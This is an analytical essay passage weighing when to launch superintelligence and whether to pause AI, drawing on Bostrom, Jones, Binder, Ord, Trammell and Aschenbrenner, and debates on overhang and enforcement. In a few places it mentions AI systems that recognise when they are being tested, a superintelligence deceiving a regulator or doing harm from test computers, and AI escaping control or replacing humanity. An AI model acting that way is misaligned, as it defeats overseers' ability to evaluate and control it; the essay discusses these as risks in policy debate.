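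Death rates may change around the same time. If near-AGI systems made the world so dangerous that death rates doubled, the best pause would be a little shorter. If medicine without AGI brought death rates down to the 1,400-year level, the best pause would be longer. With a discount rate of 3%, the difference isn't dramatic, but people who discount the future at only 1.5% would be willing to wait a long time for the risk to become very low.

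### Learning from tests

Waiting also gives people time to find out how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a test every time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the developers should lower their estimate to about 24%, and if it fails, they should raise it to about 64%. They can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk after a single pass, but they can identify a very dangerous system from repeated failures. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on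 the results. The model also doesn't account for systems that can tell when they are being tested.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time is now for someone with eight years left to live and in about 13 years for someone with sixty years left. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

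Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. This view, known as prioritarianism, mostly favours an earlier launch, because it gives more weight to the old and the sick. Giving more weight to the poor does not seem to favour delay either. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

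The result depends on who counts as badly off. If the worst off are those with the shortest total lives, an earlier launch still looks better in rich countries, but he is unsure about poor ones, where many children die young. He also considers the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, people would gain less from superintelligence and the young have the most to lose, so the best launch date is much later. He rejects this view because people tire of old age for reasons such as pain and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. Even now, in a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

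This supports the claim that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own. A grandmother may want superintelligence soon for her own sake but later for her grandchildren's. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because her grandchildren love her too and may want it sooner for her sake.

He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before using it at full scale. But he says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because real pauses can backfire in many ways.

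### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have asked a similar question about income. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simple model, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year makes people richer but adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the wellbeing people get from consumption (notes on an earlier talk, from the Princeton webinar series Markus Academy, 2023).

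Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The gain and the risk balance when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. If a year of life is now worth six times yearly consumption, a planner should continue with AI until that value reaches ten times.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Economists measure this with another γ, which applies to consumption instead of years of life. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and when it is 3, to an eighth. With the figures above, the results are:

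| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

A planner who thinks that people always have good uses for more money accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction from AI. A planner who thinks that extra money matters much less as people get richer stops developing AI after a few years, because richer people also have more to lose by dying. The planners agree about what AI will do and how dangerous it is, so better safety testing wouldn't settle their disagreement.

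Bostrom reports that in Jones's analysis, the planner should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra consumption brings diminishing benefits, whereas an extra year of life gives people more time to enjoy everything they have. Suppose AI makes nobody richer but halves a death rate of 2.5% a year, so that people live for another 80 years on average instead of 40. Without discounting, a one-off risk of death of up to 50% would leave average life expectancy no lower. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit falls to 23%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical gains, and faster growth adds little to it unless people value extra consumption highly.

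The answers also depend on modelling choices. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to consider whether to pause AI as well as whether to use it. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had sometimes missed the best solution. With the corrected code, a pause was best in some cases where the original code had not found a pause. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a newer paper on how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. It is useful to add spending to these models because money can speed up safety research without delaying cures.

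### How certain is the long life?

In Bostrom's main models, a successful launch always brings very long lives. But ageing might be hard to reverse even for an AI that does what people want, or governments might fail to get the treatments to most people. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 77%. It stays this high because even a small chance of 1,400 years adds a lot to the average. If people also discount the future at 3% a year, the break-even risk falls to 7%. Anyone who finds both assumptions reasonable has much less reason to hurry than the 97% figure suggests.

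The 10% could also be the share of people who get the treatment. The average would be the same, but those who took the risk and those who benefited would largely be different people. Bostrom discusses how the best date varies with age and wealth, but he sets aside the question of who would get more of the benefits.

Some critics object that the models leave out outcomes worse than death. For example, a superintelligence, or the people who control it, might keep others alive in misery. In the models, a catastrophe has a value of zero, as if everyone died painlessly. If a failed launch instead had a value of minus 1,400 good years of life, the break-even risk in the simplest model would be about 49%. Even a modest chance of such an outcome lowers the risk people should accept, though few people expect every failed launch to be that bad.

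Another criticism is that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. He agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer wait, and he calculates how much longer. But a 30-year-old who expects biologists to slow ageing considerably by 2060 has little reason to take a large risk now. In reply to critics, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to give people more time, though progress so far has been slow. He also thought that freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them might already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it. Narrower AI tools might speed up the biology, which would give people part of the benefit of superintelligence without launching it. That is the aim of several proposals for restraint.

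### Killing 97 people in 100

Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. One critic used this against him with the example of a machine that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would then be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. In the simplest model, using the machine is just as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of saving everyone, but almost everybody would call using the machine mass murder.

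Bostrom replied that the simplest model leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed, and that life expectancy isn't all that matters. He also thought there might be a moral difference between actively killing people and letting technology advance. And the machine would create a terrible inequality between the living and the dead, even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

The moral difference he mentions is real, but a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. The inequality also means that some people are left to have children and rebuild after the machine is used, whereas a failed launch leaves nobody. Anyone who cares even a little about humanity's survival therefore has a reason to prefer the machine, so if using it is monstrous, the gamble can hardly be acceptable. The later models don't completely avoid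 this problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people following the basic timing rule would still launch when the chance of killing everyone is 32%.

### What people want for their children

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation covers people's wellbeing but not most of their preferences. He cares about future generations, for example, and the models give that no weight. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is 58, so the models would put him among those with more to gain from an early launch.

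His objection is strong because it doesn't depend on the impersonal view. A mother alive today may want her daughter to have children, and want there to be a world for them. If nobody survives, she doesn't get what she wants, so we can count her wish even if we judge policies only by what they do for people alive today.

Even a weak preference for humanity's survival lengthens the best wait. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is 9.4 years, with a 19% risk at launch. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the survival of humanity as a whole, likewise found that accepting risks of a few percent could easily be rational.

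Bostrom has answered that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex morality, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, so the view is closer to how governments act than critics suggest. His critics replied that governments do plan for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for hundreds of years, and that caring less about the future is very different from not caring whether there is one.

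Philosophers often study views they don't fully hold. But Häggström worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice, and that Bostrom can then say he was only exploring an assumption. This worry has some merit because, although the paper's abstract states the assumption, the surgery comparison and the nautical advice are much easier to remember than the qualifications.

The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone will die anyway, so extinction only changes when and how. In his view, the dead can't mind being dead because they experience nothing, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. He would therefore accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI completely, though he thinks some safety work is worthwhile.

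It is hard to see how Decker can treat long lives as valuable when he counts the benefits of AGI and as unimportant when he counts the risks. If it matters little when people die, it also matters little whether superintelligence lets them live to 1,400 instead of 80. But if a longer life is worth a great deal, a child who dies in a failed launch loses a great deal, and calling her death a reshuffling of deaths that were coming anyway doesn't make the loss smaller.

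### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström notes that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's consent, which a surgeon needs. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the development of superintelligence, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Decker points out that every driver puts others at risk, and concludes that the debate must be about how large the risk is. But the size of a risk also affects whose permission someone needs, which is why a company has to ask the neighbors before building a chemical plant next to their houses, while a driver doesn't have to ask anyone before setting out.

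A majority vote would not fully solve the problem. The best dates for someone with eight years left and someone with sixty are 13 years apart, so voters' interests could differ widely even if they all agreed about the risk. The young could outvote a dying patient who wants to take the chance, or, in an ageing country, older voters could outvote the young. But a vote would count wishes that the models leave out.

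Decker believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström believes that most would find the offer absurd. Neither cites a survey, and people's answers would probably depend on the details of the offer. A pollster could ask what risk people would accept for themselves and for their children, and whether they would still take the offer if they could wait ten years for a safer one.

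## Would humanity's long-term prospects be better or worse without advanced AI?

Polls can only survey people who are alive now, but on the impersonal view, most of those with something to gain or lose don't exist yet, and there could be an enormous number of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people never live because humanity is slow to develop advanced technology.

### What a second of delay costs

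His estimate starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation that built planet-sized computers around them might get 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If a simulated person is a person, the supercluster could therefore hold 10³⁸ people at once. Each century of delay in settling it would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second of delay. For those who doubt that simulated people would count, his lower figure allows only ten billion biological humans per star, which still comes to more than ten trillion lives per second.

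Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years to use, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of them, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk that nobody ever settles the stars. By the same reasoning, delaying AI by ten years is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than one in 100 million.

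To accept this conclusion, it is enough to think that more good lives are better, whoever lives them and whenever. One doesn't have to be a strict utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible. Bostrom thinks a little discounting of the future would not change the conclusion, but ordinary discount rates would. At 3% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a life today. The conclusion also fails on the person-affecting view, which is why Bostrom's 2026 life-expectancy models support much shorter delays.

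*Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* raises a different objection: a dangerous world makes the distant future worth less. If humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one more, because the later risks would remain. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the risk eventually falling close to zero and staying there. Some people expect AI to bring this about. If they are right, the possibility of a future lasting billions of years is a reason to build AI as well as a reason to be cautious about it.

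### A halt that never ends

Bostrom counts a permanent loss of potential as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, never developing the technology to leave Earth would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, even if everyone lived in comfort.

Suppose Earth's population stays at ten billion for another 100,000 years, with lives about as good as today's, until a supervolcano kills everyone. About ten trillion people would have lived in that time. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a settled supercluster would produce that many in less than a second. On this view, the difference between permanent stagnation and extinction next year is tiny.

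If advanced AI is necessary for a great future, a permanent ban can't be the safe option on the impersonal view. A temporary pause is also risky if it might become permanent, and how likely that is depends on how governments set up and enforce the pause. If a pause cut the risk of a catastrophic launch from 10% to 7% but had a 4% chance of never ending, humanity's chance of a great future would fall from 90% to 89.3%.

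Some longtermists, who think that influencing the distant future is among our most important moral tasks, argue that AI is in practice necessary because they doubt that unaided humans could govern societies light years apart or build probes that copy themselves. But people have had modern science for only a few centuries, and nobody knows what they could do in ten thousand years. If human scientists needed that long to achieve what AI could do in a decade, and humanity survived in the meantime, the delay would be only as bad as adding a thousandth of a percentage point to existential risk.

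### Dead by default

Joscha Bach claims that existential risk is higher without AI. In *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, he says that "per default, we are dead". He compares humanity to locusts in a swarm, because our population quickly grew to several billion after ages at a few hundred million, and he doubts we can keep living this way. He also thinks the world now changes too fast for leaders to plan far ahead. AI might help by letting everyone check how a decision would affect the rest of the planet.

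Bach was talking mainly about the end of a peaceful, technological civilisation with plenty of food, which people might survive. The interviewer pointed out that "by default" could refer to the next century or the next few million years, and asked how likely it was that half of all people would die within fifty years for reasons other than AI. Bach said he couldn't give any numbers. Without a probability or a date, his claim doesn't help us decide when to build AI. A species that can expect to last another million years has about a one in 100,000 chance of dying out in any given decade, which gives it little reason to hurry.

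Writers on rationalist and effective altruist forums are usually more specific. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* ranks synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, as the greatest danger apart from AI. A laboratory might accidentally or deliberately make a virus that spreads easily and kills everyone who catches it. An aligned superintelligence could shut down such research or develop defences, so some people want to build one quickly despite the risks. Others add economic stagnation, totalitarianism and falling birth rates, though these dangers would probably take several generations to become critical.

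The essay's title contains the obvious reply. If AI helps people make dangerous viruses before it helps stop them, developing it faster brings both the danger and the cure sooner. The forum argument is strongest if the cure follows soon after the danger.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a speaker hopes that AI will come before any revolution in biotechnology. Suppose synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI would each carry a 5% risk of extinction on arrival. Humanity's chance of surviving all three would be about 86% if AI came last, but 95% if AI came first and made the other two safe. The same reasoning also supports slowing down the other two, and the case for developing AI first is weaker if waiting would make AI much safer.

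### Ten years on Toby Ord's estimates

To decide whether these dangers justify building AI, we have to compare its step risk with the state risk it would remove. If the alternative is never to build it, all the danger it would ever prevent counts in its favour. If the alternative is to build it ten years later, only the danger it would prevent during those ten years counts, and we have to weigh that against how much research in that time would reduce the step risk.

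Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the dangers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are his personal judgments of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years:

| Source of danger | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
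| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |

Without AI, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is just under 9%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.09% a year, or 0.9% over ten years. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and a successful launch would end all the other dangers. Waiting ten years would then improve humanity's chances if research in that time cut the launch risk below about 9.2%. If AI could end only the danger from engineered pandemics, cutting the launch risk to just below 9.7% would be enough.

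Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the non-AI danger over the next decade were three times as high, research would have to cut the launch risk to about 7.5%, which would still be a modest achievement for ten years' work. His 10% estimate for AI risk also includes the chance that nobody builds advanced AI this century, so he must think the risk is higher if somebody does.

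Natural disasters add little to the risk of delaying advanced AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of natural disasters ending humanity is less than one in 870,000 per year. At that rate, even a thousand-year delay would add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the risk. People who say we need AI to stop asteroids may be right in the very long run, but the risk is too small to make developing it urgent.

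### Binder's rule for when to launch

Binder's model from 2021 turns this comparison into a rule for the best date. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until year t without superintelligence, and q(t) the chance that a launch in that year would succeed. The chance of reaching a good future is then

V(t) = S(t) × q(t)

Waiting lowers S by a fraction k each year, where k is the background risk, but safety research raises q. It pays to wait as long as q rises by a larger fraction than S falls:

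q′(t)/q(t) > k

Now suppose that research steadily reduces the launch risk at a rate r, defined as in Bostrom's life-expectancy models. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

p* = k/(k + r)

With a starting risk of 10% and Ord's non-AI danger of about 0.09% a year, this gives the following results:

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch at a risk of | Best wait | Chance of a good future |
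|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% (already low enough) | none | 90% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 18 years | 90.2% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 23 years | 97.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6 years | 99.3% |

If research cuts the risk from advanced AI by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk is below 1%. Bostrom's threshold at the same rate of progress was 19% for people who care only about their own lifespan. The thresholds differ because each person's yearly risk of dying is much greater than humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

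When research cuts the risk from AI by only 1% a year, waiting 18 years adds just 0.2 percentage points to humanity's chances. Even a slight chance of the delay becoming permanent could easily cancel that gain. If the background risk were 1% a year, humanity would have a 63% chance of catastrophe each century without AI. If research then cut the risk from AI by 10% a year, humanity should launch it after little more than a year, at a risk of about 9%. Much of the disagreement between people like Bach and Ord could depend on whether the annual background risk is nearer 1% or 0.1%.

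A government that fears being destroyed in a nuclear war might use the higher figure and launch advanced AI at a 9% risk. Binder therefore thinks that sharing a new safety technique could increase existential risk if it made a launch just safe enough to tempt such a government.

If the background risk of extinction never falls below some level above zero, humanity will eventually die out without AI. Humanity should then launch AI at some point, no matter how dangerous it is, because even a 1% chance of success is better than none. But extinction might be thousands of years away, and people might find other ways to reduce the background risk before then.

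The model also depends on r, the rate at which safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what regulators could promise without knowing it. In his main scenario, a company developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then catches up with its original plan no more than a year late, the chance falls to 8%. It can catch up because its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year, development work that used to take half of its computers takes only an eighth. But these numbers rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and an assumption about how productive safety research is. If the research is much less productive than assumed, the company can't both keep the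 danger below the limit and finish on time.

Gan also counts the danger from AI models already in use, which Binder leaves out. A slowdown prolongs that danger without reducing the number of risky advances a company has to make, so it can increase the overall risk unless it comes with extra safety work.

### Does faster growth make us safer?

Binder treats the background risk as given, but new technology changes it. Vaccines lower it, for example, while cheap tools for editing viruses raise it. Aschenbrenner studied economic growth and extinction years before he wrote *Situational Awareness*, and concluded in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

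Imagine a lorry on a mountain road under a crumbling cliff. If it drives twice as fast, it spends half as long in danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, technology moves through a series of levels in the same way. Each level A carries a yearly risk of catastrophe δ(A), and the speed of progress determines how many years humanity spends there. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the total danger:

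X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed at A) dA

If X is finite, faster progress reduces it, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the current one, since humanity has to pass through them anyway. If X is infinite, humanity is doomed and faster progress in this range makes no difference. If progress stops for good, the yearly risk never goes away, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

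Technology might still become more dangerous as it advances, but the second part of the argument is that richer societies spend more on safety. Someone with plenty of money gives up little wellbeing to pay for protection and has a better life to protect. The risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, which economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

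That gain is small compared with the risks people usually attribute to AI. If AI brought the ten-year jump but also added more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, humanity's chances would fall. The simulation doesn't support accepting a 10% risk from AI unless AI does far more than speed up ordinary progress.

The cliff model also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology. It might come from introducing it instead, as if the lorry's vibrations shook the rocks loose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta):

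- If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk. Doubling the speed when ζ is 0.5 reduces it by about 29%.
- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. Each new technology carries the same risk whether it arrives this year or next.
- If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises the total risk. Doubling the speed when ζ is 1.5 increases it by about 41%.

With risks of this kind, stopping completely is safest, because nobody ever takes the later risks. AI fits this part of the model better than the cliff, at least if the main danger is the launch itself. Its ζ is probably above 1 if developers need time to learn from each system before they build the next.

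Good policy can help here too. With the simulation's parameter values, faster growth lowers total risk unless ζ is above 5, provided that society has already started to invest in safety. This result depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses, which can work no matter how many laboratories are running experiments. Protective equipment doesn't meet this condition because every laboratory needs its own.

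The optimistic result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one counterexample, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival drops from a positive number to zero. Many advocates of a pause similarly fear that AI will improve much faster than alignment research or regulation.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell say their argument does not justify leaving risky technology unregulated, since growth reduces danger largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also assume that governments use the extra wealth well. Critics in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubt that wealth is what matters, because a country that fears conquest may spend heavily on dangerous weapons however well its people live. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise mentions that poor coordination could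 stop richer societies from buying safety. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, since the companies and countries leading AI development are already among the richest in the world and are still racing.

Even in his original version, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be impossible to avert under some conditions. In a newer version of the joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by speeding up, but growing faster than that adds risk. The results support growth over permanent stagnation much more clearly than they support fast AI development over a pause of a few years.

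### What if AI successors are just as valuable?

Some effective altruists argue that the usual longtermist case for delaying AI isn't utilitarian. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to settle the stars, but an AI that killed or replaced humanity might settle them itself and create vast numbers of minds with good lives. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to every being that can feel or have preferences should therefore see much less difference between a human future and an AI future. On this view, people who treat the two as completely different care about humans as a species, as a nationalist might care about a nation more than the people in it.

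The argument's defenders accept that the deaths of the people alive at the time would be terrible. But if the distant future would be about as good either way, the case for delay has to depend on how delay would affect people alive today, many of whom might benefit from getting AI sooner. They also point out that every generation eventually dies and leaves the world to others.

Critics reply that we don't know whether AIs will be conscious. If they aren't, a galaxy full of them might contain nothing of value to anyone. Defenders answer that many effective altruists believe consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, so a computer could have it. If they're right, conscious AIs are possible, but we still don't know whether the AIs that take over will be conscious or have good lives.

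Another reply is that our children will share far more of our values than AIs will. They inherit our culture and biology, so they will probably care about friendship and want their own children to be happy. An AI that escaped human control might want something we would find pointless. Defenders say that AIs won't have random goals, because developers train them on human writing. They also ask whose values we should use, since humans disagree. These are fair points, but an AI that killed everyone would lack a value that most humans share.

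Some critics also think we owe something to the next few generations of humans in particular. They argue that we inherited institutions and wealth from people who expected us to pass them on, and that giving this inheritance to machines might break that understanding. This reason isn't utilitarian, so it partly confirms the original charge, though many people who support a pause never claimed to be utilitarians.

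The utilitarian case for delay still holds even if the defenders are right that we have too little evidence to judge whether an AI future would be better or worse than a human one. Even if we expect an AI takeover to produce 99% as much value as a human future, losing the other 1% would be an astronomical loss. At Bostrom's exchange rate, a ten-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a takeover by more than one in a million. The case disappears only if we expect the AI future to be almost exactly as good, or better. If we have no idea which future would be better, finding out before a takeover is very valuable, because nobody could reverse the takeover afterwards.

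The usual case for delay therefore depends on a claim about the value of AI minds that supporters of delay rarely defend. Someone confident that AI successors would live better lives than humans could reject delay on purely utilitarian grounds. Most people would reject that conclusion, and they can do so by giving weight to the wishes of people alive today or to the survival of humanity.

### Could narrower AI or slower science do the job?

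Humanity may not need superintelligence to protect itself from other dangers. During a delay of ten or twenty years, protection against engineered pandemics only has to keep the danger low until superintelligence can be launched more safely. Governments could pay for better virus detection, faster vaccine production and stricter laboratory rules, and could use narrow AI tools to help. If such measures halved Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, a ten-year delay would carry about 0.7% of existential risk from non-AI sources instead of 0.9%.

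The reduction in risk is modest because half or more of the danger in Ord's table comes from unforeseen or miscellaneous sources. A specialised tool is hard to build against a threat nobody has foreseen. A superintelligence might cope better with such threats, but it might also cause some of them. Nuclear war is a different kind of problem, since governments already know how to reduce the number of warheads and mostly lack the trust to do it.

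Narrow tools have risks too. A program that predicts which changes would make a virus harmless might also predict which would make it deadly. Whether such a tool makes people safer depends on who can use it and on whether defenders can act on its results faster than attackers. Wastewater monitoring doesn't have this problem because it would be little help to someone trying to start a pandemic.

Slowing all of science would be a much blunter method, because it would delay the vaccines and detection systems that protect people from existing dangers as well as delaying dangerous discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly considers directing effort towards goals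 other than faster science, without trying to slow science down. It finds that several years of such work could be quite valuable if transformative AI might come soon.

Governments would have to choose the right technologies to support, and they often can't tell in advance which ones will turn out to be dangerous. But they don't need to classify every technology correctly to make people safer. For example, they could fund vaccine factories this year, which would protect people whether superintelligence arrives in five years or fifty.

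## What could go wrong with a general halt?

Halting work on more advanced AI could do harm even if every developer in every country took part. No careless rival could then pull ahead, and safety researchers would have the time they want. But Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or even just the campaign for one, might backfire.

Some of the risks Bostrom lists could arise without an actual pause. If campaigners warn of disaster, nobody stops and nothing terrible happens, people may ignore the next warning. Some campaigners might turn to violence, AI companies might unite to play down the risks, and talk of AI's power might make governments race harder to get it. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. Other risks come from a pause that is too early or badly designed. People might decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again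 when it would help, or companies might fill in forms instead of making their systems safer. A pause could also cause a recession, and people who expect to get poorer may fight harder over what they have. Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of this is, so the length of his list doesn't show how much it should count against pausing.

### The 2023 debate

In 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among forecasters, activists and longtermists. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that they all thought AI was dangerous but couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would help.

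Nobody would argue for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for that year, even though many had signed its letter. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway. Afterwards, everyone would be in the same position as before, but with faster computers.

Some people preferred a "surgical" pause. Developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced systems to experiment on, and then stop for almost as long as their lead allowed. Others wanted to stop until governments had set up an agency to check each new frontier model, as the US Food and Drug Administration checks new medicines. Regulators tend to block too much rather than too little. Astral Codex Ten points out that American drug approval keeps out dangerous medicines but also delays good ones, and that people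 who think AI might destroy the world should perhaps accept a similar tradeoff. A third group wanted to stop completely, because a superintelligence might trick the agency into approving it or do harm from inside the agency's test computers.

Much of this disagreement was about whether anyone would notice the danger in time. A surgical pause works only if developers can tell when they are close to dangerous AI, and an agency helps only if dangerous systems fail its tests.

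### Overhang

AI improves when researchers find better methods or get more and faster chips. A ban on training large models slows the search for methods a little, since researchers have fewer large models to test them on, but chip makers carry on as before. When the ban ends, companies can use all the chips and methods that accumulated during it, and AI may improve in one large jump. Developers then lose the chance to find and fix problems in intermediate models, while the stakes are lower, and the public loses the chance to get used to those models. In an extreme case that Bostrom mentions, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds them.

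In the main scenario of Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. If the company pauses for a year at the start, it resumes with four times the computing power and makes the same progress in about 11 months. The year's pause therefore delays the final system by only about five months.

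Even if safety researchers learn nothing from the pause, it lowers the chance of an irreversible loss of control in this model from 75% to about 70%. The company moves through the dangerous intermediate models faster afterward, so people are exposed to them for less time. But Gan assumes that an advance carries the same danger however quickly it happens (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms), and people who worry about overhang reject that assumption. If ζ is higher, the rush after the pause could be worse than steady progress, and nobody has measured ζ for AI.

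The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules. But companies buy chips partly to train bigger models, so a long halt would probably reduce their orders, though they would still need chips to serve customers. Governments could also limit chip production, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, or gradually raise the permitted size of training runs when the halt ends.

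A gradual restart requires the halt to end as planned. If an international agreement broke down, nothing would stop both sides from using all their chips at once. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes the unused computing power as "dry tinder". For this reason the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would lose their chips if the deal collapsed. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to an agreement that might collapse after five years than to one that governments can end slowly.

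### Safety research without new systems

Alignment researchers learn by experimenting on AI systems, and during a halt they get no new ones. Bostrom points out that nobody yet knows which algorithms AGI will use, so researchers can't check whether their methods will work on it. He expects alignment progress to slow within a few years even with a finished AGI to study, so it would presumably slow sooner with a weaker system.

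For now, though, researchers still have plenty to do with existing models, such as developing more reliable safety tests. A one-year halt is unlikely to leave them with nothing to study, but a thirty-year halt might.

How governments enforce the halt may matter more in the short run. According to the AI Futures Project, a simple way to enforce it is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors can check this without judging anyone's research, but it leaves safety researchers at these companies with no computing power. With an exception for safety research, inspectors would have to tell it apart from work that makes AI more capable, and most projects involve some of both.

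To address this, the group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly used the exception to improve its models would then pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of these experiments to protect them, making the experiments less useful. The group would start by reserving about 5% of computing power for published safety research and raise the share to about 25% if the arrangement worked.

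In Gan's model, safety researchers learn at half their usual speed during a pause in which all computing power goes to customers. If the company instead gives the researchers the computing power it normally uses to improve its models, they learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual. Both figures are assumptions, but they show why two pauses of the same length could have very different results.

### The power to enforce a halt

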